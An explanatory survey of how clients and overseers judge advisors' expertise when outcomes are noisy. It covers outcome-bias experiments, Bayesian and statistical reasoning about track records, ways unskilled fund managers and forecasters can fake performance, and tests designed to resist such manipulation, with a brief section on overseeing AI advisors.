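# How people judge the expertise of advisors when outcomes are noisy

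## Judging an advisor when good advice can fail

An advisor is a person or an AI system whose forecasts or recommendations someone else may act on. In fields such as finance, forecasting and betting, good advice often fails and bad advice often succeeds, so a client who judges advisors by their results can easily mistake luck for expertise. Psychologists and economists have measured how people deal with this problem, and philosophers have asked whether someone without expertise can recognise it in others.

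A famous bet shows the difficulty. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet that the inflation-adjusted price of a basket of five metals (chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) would rise over ten years, and the economist Julian Simon bet that it would fall. In effect, they recommended opposite trades. By 1990 all five adjusted prices had fallen, and Simon won. A client who had listened to both men and could keep only one as an advisor would presumably keep Simon.

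Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, calculated who would have won the bet in every ten-year window between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich's side would have won 61.2% of the 98 windows, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst. Because the windows overlap heavily, they amount to only about ten separate decades of evidence. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier decade-by-decade count in which Simon would have won five of ten decades by large margins, as well as the century as a whole. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the bet as Simon selling Ehrlich's portfolio short and concludes that Ehrlich, with a carefully built portfolio, should win more often than not.

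These counts don't show whether Simon was lucky. He may have had good reasons to think metals were expensive in 1980 in particular, and the price history of other decades can't rule that out. But a client who has seen only one result would struggle to tell whether he had good reasons or was lucky.

### Skill, noise and the Brier score

Skill is the part of an advisor's performance that would carry over to new questions. Noise is variation in outcomes that is unrelated to the quality of the advice. An advisor's track record, the list of past calls and their outcomes, reflects both skill and noise but doesn't separate them.

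Outcomes can be very noisy even when people have excellent information. In November 2023 the investment firm Elm Wealth (2024) gave 118 young adults trained in finance $50 each to trade stocks and bonds, and showed them the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with the price data blacked out. They still traded poorly. Their own mistakes probably explain some of this, but a trader who knows tomorrow's news still doesn't know how prices will react to it.

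A trade also reveals less about how sure the advisor was than a forecast stated as a probability does. The usual way of scoring such forecasts comes from meteorology, where *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) set out a rule for grading rain forecasts. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

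Suppose the true chance really is 70%, and three advisors state different probabilities:

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Over many questions, the advisor who honestly reports 70% confidence scores best of the three, and the one who claims certainty scores worst. But on any single question, the advisor who claims certainty has a 70% chance of scoring best, so a client who compares their scores on only one question will usually pick the worst forecaster.

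Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. It is desirable, but a well-calibrated advisor can still be of little use. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but shown no ability to tell wet days from dry ones. On Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern score, lower is better. That forecaster would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. The gap between the two scores is a better sign of skill than either score alone, although ten forecasts are very few.

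### What the client already knows

How much a client can learn from a result depends on what the client knew beforehand. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, sort information by who holds it. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew when deciding. Judge information is what only the person evaluating the decision knows, typically the outcome. Joint information is what both knew.

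They illustrate the difference with a deck of cards, and their example can be extended to advisors. Suppose an advisor tells a client to pay $5 for a bet that returns $20 if a card drawn from an ordinary shuffled deck is red, and the card is black. The advice was still excellent, because the bet was worth $10 on average. The client could see that as well as the advisor could, so the black card adds nothing to the client's judgment of the advice. Now suppose that nobody has told the client what is in the deck, and the advisor claims to have looked through it and found three red cards for every black one. A black card now counts against the advisor, since it is twice as likely to come from an evenly split deck as from the deck the advisor described. It is still weak evidence, because an honest advisor would see a black card one time in four.

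Most clients don't know the odds and can't see everything the advisor saw, so they are right to pay some attention to results. Baron and Hershey agree that someone who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed may reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew. Many people who sell financial advice have such a motive. But each result is weak evidence of skill, because an advisor who is right 60% of the time is only 1.2 times as likely to get a given call right as one who flips a coin.

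Outcome bias is the mistake of rating a decision by its result even when the judge already knows everything the decider knew. Baron and Hershey found it in their experiments, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 692 participants. This strict definition has caused some argument. Hershey and Baron later objected that other research on judging by outcomes had failed to show a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, answered that researchers can study the habit without first deciding whether it is an error. Under the strict definition, a client who drops an advisor after a loss may be biased, or may be drawing a sensible inference about things the advisor kept private, and an observer can't tell which from the client's choice alone.

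A related habit is recency weighting, which means giving later results more influence than earlier ones. This makes sense if the advisor's skill is changing, but otherwise the client discounts part of a record that was probably already too short to judge skill reliably.

### Goldman's novice

A client can look at more than an advisor's results. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether novices can make justified choices between rival experts without becoming experts themselves. His novice has no opinions on the subject, or none worth relying on, and so has to judge the experts without being able to check their claims directly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a critical reply, agrees that trying to settle the disputed question oneself is extremely unpromising.

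Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for judging experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for policy makers, rephrases these as plain questions, such as "who has the numbers on their side?"

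Arguments are of limited help to a novice, because much of an expert's case rests on claims the novice can't check. But the novice can watch experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the rival never does, Goldman counts that as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is much warier of quick and smooth delivery, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce without knowing more. Psychologists would class smooth delivery as a fluency cue. People rely on fluency cues when they treat the ease of reading, hearing or following advice as a sign that it is right.

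The number of people who agree with an advisor can also be misleading. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, however many they are, because they would have agreed even if the guru had been wrong. The same is true of a follower who adopts the guru's view only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. A second expert's agreement counts as evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

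An advisor's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Checking an expert's past answers seems to require knowing the right ones, which a novice doesn't. Goldman's solution is to wait. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone outside there that day will know. Someone who repeatedly predicts such things correctly must know something that others don't.

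That argument works well for eclipses, which astronomers can predict with little interference from chance, but it is weaker when outcomes are noisy. Goldman points out that many of the questions experts answer have far more than two possible answers, so a guess is unlikely to be right. A doctor picks one medicine from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon could have gone wrong in indefinitely many ways. A trading call is close to the opposite extreme, because the price goes up or down and a guesser will be right about half the time. Goldman's optimism applies to such advisors only when they have a long track record.

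Noise in track records can also affect other evidence on the list. Goldman allows experts with proven records to vouch for the people they train and appraise. If an expert's record was a lucky streak, the credentials based on it are less reliable too. Agreement can have a similar problem, since ten commentators who came to agree with Simon because he won in 1990 are all reacting to one event. An advisor's interests and arguments remain as visible as before, although Baron and Hershey note that a known outcome draws attention to whichever arguments it seems to support.

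### The overseer of an AI advisor

An overseer is a person responsible for deciding whether to rely on, correct or replace an AI advisor. Many overseers are professionals in the field concerned, but expertise of this kind is relative, so they can still be novices compared with the advisor. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosopher Jäger, under which a source is an authority for a particular person in a particular domain partly because it is substantially better placed than that person to gain the knowledge they seek. For example, an experienced fund manager who oversees a system with better judgment than her own is a novice relative to it. She would hardly need the system if she could reliably tell its good calls from its bad ones by thinking them through.

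She also has less of Goldman's other evidence. Credentials are scarce. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026), a paper on education, describes AI systems gaining authority through sheer use, without the formal authorisation and accountability that human experts have. Delivery is a worse guide than usual. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, warn that most citizens have never before met a machine that can pass for a human expert through its use of language. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a visible chain of reasoning encourages users to see the system as their superior and defer to it. And if several AI advisors are copies of one model, their agreement adds about as little evidence as agreement among the guru's followers.

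So the overseer relies on the track record, as the client did. Her one advantage is that an AI system can answer thousands of test questions in the time a human advisor takes to answer a few. But results from real use arrive no faster for an AI system than for a person, and an update can replace the system whose record she has been reading.

### Keeping the lucky and dropping the unlucky

Clients and overseers can mistakenly keep an advisor who was merely lucky or drop a skilled one who was unlucky. Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, discuss the same two errors for investors choosing fund managers. They use the statistical terms, calling it a Type I error to pick an unskilled manager and a Type II error to pass over a skilled one.

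For a given track record, guarding against trusting an unskilled advisor makes rejecting a skilled one more likely. Among thousands of fund managers, many will look good purely by luck, and many of those will pass an ordinary significance test. Fewer will pass a stricter test, but more skilled managers will fail it too. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, and Harvey and Liu give the example of an investor who considers hiring an unskilled manager five times as bad as missing a skilled one. They criticize existing methods for ignoring the misses, and found that one prominent method could easily detect no skill even when a significant fraction of funds were outperforming. Ordinary clients are likely to neglect misses as well, if only because few people keep track of the advice of someone they have fired.

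CFA Institute's *Investment Manager Selection* (2025), a training text for investment professionals, applies the two errors to keeping and firing managers as well as hiring them. It defines a Type I error as hiring or retaining a manager who then underperforms expectations, and wrongly equates this with the manager having no skill. Skilled managers can underperform too, so a client who uses this definition is judging the decision by its outcome. Harvey and Liu instead define skill as positive alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market or other common factors does not explain. Alpha is the right thing to look for, but clients have to estimate it from the same noisy returns.

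CFA Institute's practical advice is better than its definition. The institute tells investors to find out how a manager achieved past results and whether the process behind them is likely to continue. Investors who do this learn some of what the manager knows, which in Baron and Hershey's terms turns actor information into joint information. The more of this information investors have, the less the next result should count in their judgment of the manager.

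## What theory says a track record can show

A client who can't see how an advisor reaches a recommendation has to judge the advisor by results. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives how much each result should change the client's estimate that the advisor is skilled. It is easiest to use with odds. If one advisor in ten is skilled, the odds that a given advisor is skilled are 1 to 9. The client multiplies those odds by each result's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the advisor is skilled divided by its probability if the advisor is not.

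### What one call is worth

Suppose that 10% of advisors are right 60% of the time and the rest are right 50% of the time, like someone tossing a coin. A client picks an advisor at random, and the first call turns out to be right. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so the chance of skill rises from 10% to 11.8%. A wrong call has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and lowers the chance to 8.2%. For longer records the client multiplies the ratios together:

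| Record | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the advisor is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hit | 1.2 | 11.8% |
| 1 miss | 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 5 hits in a row | 2.5 | 22% |
| 6 hits in 10 calls | 1.2 | 12% |
| 12 hits in a row | 8.9 | 50% |
| 60 hits in 100 calls | 7.5 | 45% |

A skilled advisor should average six hits in ten calls, but that record barely raises the client's confidence that the advisor is skilled, because the four misses offset most of the evidence from the six hits. Even after 60 hits in 100 calls, the advisor is slightly more likely to be guessing than skilled.

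If an advisor's skill is constant and the calls are independent, the order of the calls makes no difference. Five hits in a row at the end of a record count for as much as five hits scattered through it, though people often read more into a streak.

How likely a successful advisor is to be skilled depends heavily on how common skill is among advisors. Five straight hits would raise the chance of skill from 50% to 71% if half of all advisors were skilled, but only from 1% to 2.5% if 1% were. Two sensible clients with different estimates of how common skill is can therefore disagree about the same record, and the record alone can't show which of them is right.

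Some clients drop an advisor after a single miss. On the first call, this rule removes 40% of the skilled advisors and 50% of the unskilled, so it hardly separates them. Applying it repeatedly leaves a slightly better group, but the client loses most of the skilled advisors. If a client started with 1,000 advisors, about 8 of the 100 skilled and 28 of the 900 unskilled would remain after five calls.

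### How many calls it takes

A statistician would fix the error rates first and then work out how long a record has to be. A common choice is a test that a coin-tosser passes 5% of the time and a skilled advisor passes 80% of the time. If the skilled advisor's true hit rate is p, the number of calls needed is approximately

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the values of the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For an advisor who is right 60% of the time, the answer is about 150 calls. For one who is right 55% of the time, it is about 620, because halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of calls. An advisor who makes one call a week would need about three years to produce the shorter record and twelve to produce the longer one. An AI advisor can get through that many test questions quickly, although benchmark scores have noise of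 their own.

An advisor who passes the 150-call test may still have no skill. In the pool of 1,000 advisors, 80 of the 100 skilled ones would pass, and so would 45 of the 900 guessers. Guessers would therefore make up more than a third of those who passed.

Investors can make a similar calculation for funds using the information ratio, which is a fund's average yearly alpha divided by the standard deviation of its yearly alphas. A manager who averages 2% alpha a year, with a standard deviation of 4%, has an information ratio of 0.5. The t-statistic, which measures how many standard errors an average lies from zero, equals the information ratio times the square root of the number of years. Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2, which a manager with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach.

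Sixteen years is optimistic because it assumes average luck. About half of all managers with a true ratio of 0.5 would still fall short of 2 after 16 years. Such a manager would need about 25 years, a large part of a career, to have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test. The formula also assumes that the manager's skill stays the same and that yearly results are independent and roughly follow a normal curve.

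### The best record in a crowd

Suppose that 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so about one person in the group should do it, and there is a 62% chance that at least one does. A client who hears only about that person will think something very unlikely happened, even though it was more likely than not that someone in the group would guess all ten.

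Starting from the right odds partly protects a client from mistaking luck for skill. In the earlier pool, ten straight hits raise the chance of skill to 41% however many advisors there are, because the starting figure of 10% already accounts for the guessers. Clients may still overestimate an advisor's skill if they forget the guessers or if someone hides the losing records. A fraudster can exploit this by telling 512 strangers that a price will rise and another 512 that it will fall, then writing again only to those who received the correct call. If he splits the remaining group in half each round, one stranger will have seen ten correct predictions after ten rounds.

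Real advisors don't come in just two kinds. If their true hit rates spread smoothly around an average m, with a standard deviation of s, a client can estimate one advisor's true rate as

estimate = (hits + k × m) / (calls + k), where k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1.

This is a form of shrinkage, which pulls an observed score toward the average of comparable advisors, more strongly when the record is short. It is equivalent to adding k imaginary calls of average quality to every record. The formula is exact if the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

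For example, if advisors' true hit rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, k is about 277. An advisor with five hits out of five then has an estimated true rate of 50.9%, one with 70 hits in 100 calls has 55.3%, and one with 580 hits in 1,000 calls has 56.3%. The client should prefer the advisor with 1,000 calls, even though that advisor's raw hit rate is the lowest. But if the standard deviation were 10 points, k would be only 24, and the estimate for the advisor with 70 hits in 100 would rise to 66%. So the client needs some idea of how much advisors differ before judging a track record.

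### When the top performers are not the most skilled

When all the records are the same length, shrinkage pulls scores toward the average without changing their order, so the advisor with the best record is still the best choice. This advisor may not be the best choice if luck affects some advisors' results more than others'.

*A normative theory of luck* compares several models of this problem. In a 1977 model associated with the organisation theorist James March, competition has already removed the less able, so differences among those who remain mostly reflect luck. Picking the top performer then does no harm but little good. In a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, early success makes later success more likely, much more so in some settings than in others. The most extreme results come mainly from settings where this effect is strong and amplifies early luck, so the very top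 performers can be less skilled on average than those just below them.

A small example with advisors shows the same effect. In the same pool, 10% of advisors are skilled, meaning they are right 60% of the time. Half of the skilled advisors and half of the rest make ten unrelated calls. The others make ten calls that all depend on a single event, such as an interest-rate cut, so they get either all ten right or none. An advisor with eight hits out of ten then has a 23% chance of being skilled, and one with nine hits has a 31% chance. But an advisor with ten hits has only a 12% chance, because nearly everyone with a perfect score made the same bet ten times. A client who noticed that the calls were linked would count them as one.

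Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, found that long survival can also be a misleading sign of skill. They simulated 50 firms, each with high skill (1 point) or low skill (0), and added a fixed amount of luck to each firm's skill. Every period they replaced the worst-performing 10% with new firms, half of them highly skilled on average. When they drew the luck from a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When they drew it from a distribution with a much longer tail, the share rose at first and then fell back to nearly 50%. Firms that had lasted 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had lasted 20.

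The likelihood ratio explains why. This table shows how much a given level of performance multiplies the odds of high skill under the two kinds of luck they used:

| Performance | Luck from a normal curve | Luck from the long-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 10 | over 13,000 | 1.2 |

If luck follows a normal curve, a score of 10 is almost impossible without skill, and skill makes it thousands of times more likely. Extreme luck does occur under the long-tailed curve, and a firm that had it would have scored about as well without its single point of skill.

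This reversal depends on luck that lasts. When Denrell and colleagues drew new luck every period, the share of skilled firms rose steadily even with the long tail, because each period was a fresh test. The reversal returned when luck accumulated from period to period and they removed enough firms each time. So a client has less reason to worry about an advisor who wins many separate small bets than about one whose reputation goes back to a single spectacular success. Ehrlich and Simon's bet looks more like the single success, since all five metals could respond to the same economic conditions.

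### Track records that unskilled managers can fake

Advisors know that clients watch their records, and some can shape those records without having any skill. So far we have ignored this and assumed that advisors simply do their best.

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, worked out how a fund manager with no skill could do this with options. Suppose he has a $100 million fund and wants to show a 10% excess return. He sells options that promise to pay $110 million if the stock market falls below a certain level on a certain day. He chooses the level so that buyers will pay about 9 cents per dollar promised, which brings in $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to cover the promise. If the market stays above the level, he reports a 10% gain. If it falls below, the whole fund goes to the option buyers.

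The chance of a crash is at most about 9% a year, so the manager has at least a 38.6% chance of reporting a 10% excess return ten years in a row. His investors gain nothing on average, since the chance of losing everything cancels out the extra returns. An analyst who applied the formula for funds to the surviving record would find no variation in the excess return, and so an infinite t-statistic. The formula assumes that returns follow a normal curve, so it doesn't account for a rare total loss that hasn't happened yet.

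By Bayes' rule, if one manager in ten can really deliver 10% every year and the other nine are faking it this way, ten perfect years raise the chance that a manager is skilled from 10% to only about 22%. Five correct calls had roughly the same effect in the earlier example.

Faking also pays well. Hedge funds often charge 2% of assets plus 20% of the excess return. Foster and Young calculate that with those fees and a safe return of 5% a year, the unskilled manager can expect to earn over $40 million in ten years on a fund that starts with $100 million. A manager who really delivered the extra 10% would earn over $80 million.

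Foster and Young examine whether investors can fix this by changing the manager's contract. A high-water mark, which pays a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, doesn't help because a faked record rises every year until the fund crashes. Paying the bonus only at the end doesn't help enough. They put the expected final bonus in their example at $43.3 million, but that seems to be what the manager would collect if the fund survived. Multiplying by the chance of survival still gives an unskilled manager about $17 million, plus yearly management fees. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund doesn't change the ratio of an unskilled manager's final wealth to a skilled one's, and managers may be able to offset their stake with trades elsewhere.

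Any penalty large enough to deter a faker will also deter a skilled manager, because a manager has to set the money aside in advance to make the penalty enforceable. Over ten years, a skilled manager could have turned each of those dollars into $2.59, a gain of $1.59 above the safe return. She will therefore sign only if the fees are worth more than $1.59 for each dollar she sets aside. The faker has a 38.6% chance of collecting the fees and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit, so he breaks even when the fees are worth the same $1.59 per dollar (0.614/0.386).

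This argument assumes that investors see only returns, that managers can trade options freely and that the unskilled manager cares only about average earnings. Foster and Young think the last assumption is mild, because a cautious manager could spread the risk by running several such funds. Investors can most easily change the first assumption, since looking at the fund's positions could reveal the options. In the published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young add that some performance measures resist manipulation, so investors can avoid giving a faker a high score, but they can't design a pay contract that only skilled managers will accept.

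Some of these managers may be sincere. A manager who sells insurance against crashes and believes he has outsmarted the market produces the same record as a con artist, and his investors face the same losses.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Clients can compare a forecaster's stated probabilities with what happened, usually by checking calibration, but a forecaster can pass this check without skill. In Brier's example, saying 30% every time would have been enough. In *Calibration*, a survey of this research, Foster and Vohra (2011) show that the check can even favour the less useful forecaster. If dry and wet days alternate forever, someone who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, while someone who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one is not, even though the second person's forecasts are far more useful.

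Foster and Vohra had proved something more surprising in 1998. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days whatsoever, as long as he may choose his forecasts partly at random. The proof treats forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the weather to make the forecaster look bad:

1. Suppose that the opponent has to reveal in advance the odds with which it will choose each sequence of weather. The forecaster can then work out the true chance of rain each day and report it, rounded to the nearest tenth, say. He will be calibrated apart from the rounding.
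2. In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the minimax theorem guarantees that a player who can randomise does as well without knowing the opponent's odds as he would by responding to them.
3. So the forecaster has some random strategy that keeps him calibrated whatever the opponent does.

The randomness is essential because, if the forecaster followed a fixed rule, the opponent could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

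A client could try stricter checks, such as calibration on even-numbered days or on days that follow rain. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster can also pass an endless list of such checks at once. In 2003, Sandroni proved a more general result for any test that ends after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass the test with, say, 95% probability, an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can also pass it with 95% probability, whatever the weather. Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem if the forecaster knows which tests the client might use and how likely each one is.

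In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) describe what this means for someone hiring an expert. Alice offers to pay Bob a fee for his theory, but he must pay a larger penalty if her test rejects it. She hopes he will accept only if he knows something. But if an ignorant Bob can pass the test whatever happens, he will accept too, even if he is as pessimistic as possible about the future. He takes almost no risk, whereas the unskilled fund manager had to risk a crash. Alice knows before any data arrive that Bob will almost certainly pass, so she learns nothing when he does.

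Olszewski and Sandroni then built a test that Bob can't reliably beat. Most ordinary tests use only the forecasts he made for the history that happened. The new test requires his whole theory in advance, including what he would predict after events that never occur. However he randomizes among theories, he will fail in some possible futures. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail in practice, and Foster and Vohra note that related tests may take an extremely long time to reject one.

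Someone who knows the true probabilities can also exploit a calibration test. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an informed expert who has a stake in what the client decides. Suppose a stock has a 20% chance of beating the market on half of all days and a 60% chance on the other half. An expert who always says 40% will be perfectly calibrated. If the client buys whenever the stated chance is at least 40%, and the expert earns a commission on each purchase, the expert earns more by always saying 40% than by reporting the true chances, because the client then buys every day instead of on half of them.

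### Ways to make tests useful again

These impossibility results rest on three strong assumptions: the client evaluates only one forecaster, the client presumes nothing about how events come about, and the forecaster has unlimited computing power. Relaxing any of these can make a useful test possible.

The Bayesian example at the start assumed that calls are independent and that each kind of advisor has a fixed chance of being right. Under that assumption, a coin-tosser can't raise their chance of being right to 60% by randomising cleverly. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) make a weaker assumption in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*. They accept only theories that a forecaster could learn from data and that eventually give firm predictions. The expert has to name a date by which she will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply, and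 an ignorant expert can't fake that. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, gives the client prior beliefs about how events might unfold and tests whether the expert predicts better than the client would by updating those beliefs. This usually separates informed experts from ignorant ones. It can reject an informed expert when the client would soon have learned the true probabilities anyway, but the client then loses little.

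Limits on computing power can also help a test catch forecasters who fake expertise. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that treats the sequence of outcomes as a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster could fake a pass only if he could factor such numbers, which they think no efficient method is likely to do. They conclude more broadly that we should be suspicious when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

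For most clients, comparing several forecasters is the most practical remedy. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose one expert repeatedly gives a 40% chance of rising unemployment in months when another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so at least one expert must eventually fail the test. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do, but an ignorant one will fail unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense.

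The client can also use likelihood ratios to compare the two experts. In each month when they disagree, a rise in unemployment multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.4/0.3, and no rise multiplies them by 0.6/0.7. If the first expert is right about the 40%, the odds in her favour will typically grow about tenfold over 100 such months. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved that a test of this kind works when one of two experts knows the true process. Either it identifies the informed expert, or the two experts' forecasts were so close that choosing between them hardly matters. Scoring rules such as the Brier score are likewise more useful for comparing forecasters than for certifying one, because a client usually doesn't know how low a score the best possible forecaster could have achieved, but can easily see which of two people scored lower on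 the same questions.

The test in Kavaler and Smorodinsky's *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) can rank either of two experts higher or leave them unranked. With an endless record, it never ranks an ignorant expert above one who knows the true probabilities, but it sometimes has to leave the two unranked. Clients who feel obliged to name a winner after every quarter give up this protection against favoring the ignorant expert.

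Comparing forecasters has a serious weakness when none of them knows anything. Foster and Vohra report Olszewski and Sandroni's result that several ignorant forecasters, working independently, can all pass a test designed to select someone who knows the truth. Feinberg and Stewart found that a stricter version of their test makes it almost impossible for two ignorant forecasters to both pass, but it also fails some experts.

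A client comparing advisors also needs to know what would have happened under the advice not taken. This is often easy in financial markets, where prices are public, but much harder for a company that followed one strategist and ignored another. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies two people who care only about looking better informed. One makes the decisions and the other recommends alternatives, and an observer sees only the results of the options actually chosen. The observer can score them in a way that eventually reveals who knows more if both commit to their choices simultaneously, but no scoring rule works in general if one can respond to the other's choice. Comparing advisors is therefore harder when a rival waits for the decision before criticising it.

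Babichenko also found that a test that identifies the better-informed decision maker can lead to bad decisions. When there are two options, any scoring rule that does this leads to decisions that may achieve no more than half of the best possible benefit, which someone choosing at random could also achieve. The decision maker is trying to win the comparison, and the choice that best displays knowledge may be bad for the people it affects.

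The client may also have to decide how long to keep testing. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) model an employer who can hire a candidate, fire them or extend a costly probation. An unsuitable candidate can put effort into faking good results, and more intensive testing gives them more reason to do so, which limits how much the employer can learn at once. The employer either waits a long time and decides correctly, or decides immediately and risks a mistake.

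## Experiments on blame and reward for luck

To isolate outcome bias, experimenters hold the odds constant and show participants everything the decision maker saw. Most such experiments have found that people still judge lucky decision makers more kindly than unlucky ones.

### Surgeons and roulette wheels

In the first of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. After a reminder to judge the thinking behind the decision, the students rated it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they gave it 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

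Each student saw both versions, spaced well apart. Across seven pairs, the successful version scored 0.70 points higher on average. Many students remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

A student might still have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man had to choose between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated his decision to take the sure $200 lower if the gamble would have won (9.3) than if it would have lost (15.1). An advisor who recommends cash will probably also be rated lower if shares then go up.

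Clients usually care more about whom to trust next than about judging a past decision. Baron and Hershey tested whether luck affects that trust by asking 111 students to imagine that a classmate was picking decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was ordinary, and the other had an unknown mix of colours. The classmate drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times. After two wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again, and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing. Most students in each group didn't change their minds.

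In half of the cases, the losing classmate had chosen better. Both classmates started with the unknown deck and then switched, but the loser had a reason to switch, while the winner had a reason to stay. The students still preferred the winner.

The judge's attention to a known result can explain only part of the bias, because Baron and Hershey found signs of the bias when a physician had chosen the surgery but not when the patient had. Some raters treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

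### Whether raters think results should count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. All four students who said that outcomes hadn't influenced them had done the same. In a later experiment, 29 of 33 people said that outcomes shouldn't count when rating a decision, and those 29 also gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

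The replication in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* found a larger bias but very different opinions about it. Each of its online participants read only one version of the heart case. The last column of this table gives the gap between success and failure in standard deviations:

| Who chose the operation | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size |
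|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The original effect sizes for these two cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but they aren't directly comparable because the original students rated both versions.

Of the 705 people who completed the survey, only 44 said they probably or definitely shouldn't consider the outcome. Those 44 showed the bias too, with an effect size of 0.64, although with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the online raters didn't accept the rule against considering outcomes, whereas Baron and Hershey's students mostly accepted it but broke it anyway. The difference may come from the design, since the students had just rated pairs of cases that differed only in their outcomes, which made the point of the question fairly obvious.

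The online raters may also have had a decent reason to consider the outcome. A physician is more likely than a patient to know something medically relevant that the description omits, and the gap was larger for physicians. Some of the gap could therefore reflect a reasonable suspicion that the decision-maker knew something the description left out.

### Paying to punish bad luck

Players in Brownback and Kuhn's (2019) *Understanding Outcome Bias*, unlike these raters, had money at stake and had to pay to punish someone. One player, the principal, started with $7 and one winning number, and won another $6 if a die landed on any of her winning numbers. The other player, the agent, had $13 and could buy her up to four more numbers at $0.50 each. The principal saw how many he bought and, in the basic version, how the die landed. She could then reduce his earnings by up to $4, paying $0.25 for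 each dollar. Players changed partners at random every round, so a principal who cared only about money would never punish anyone.

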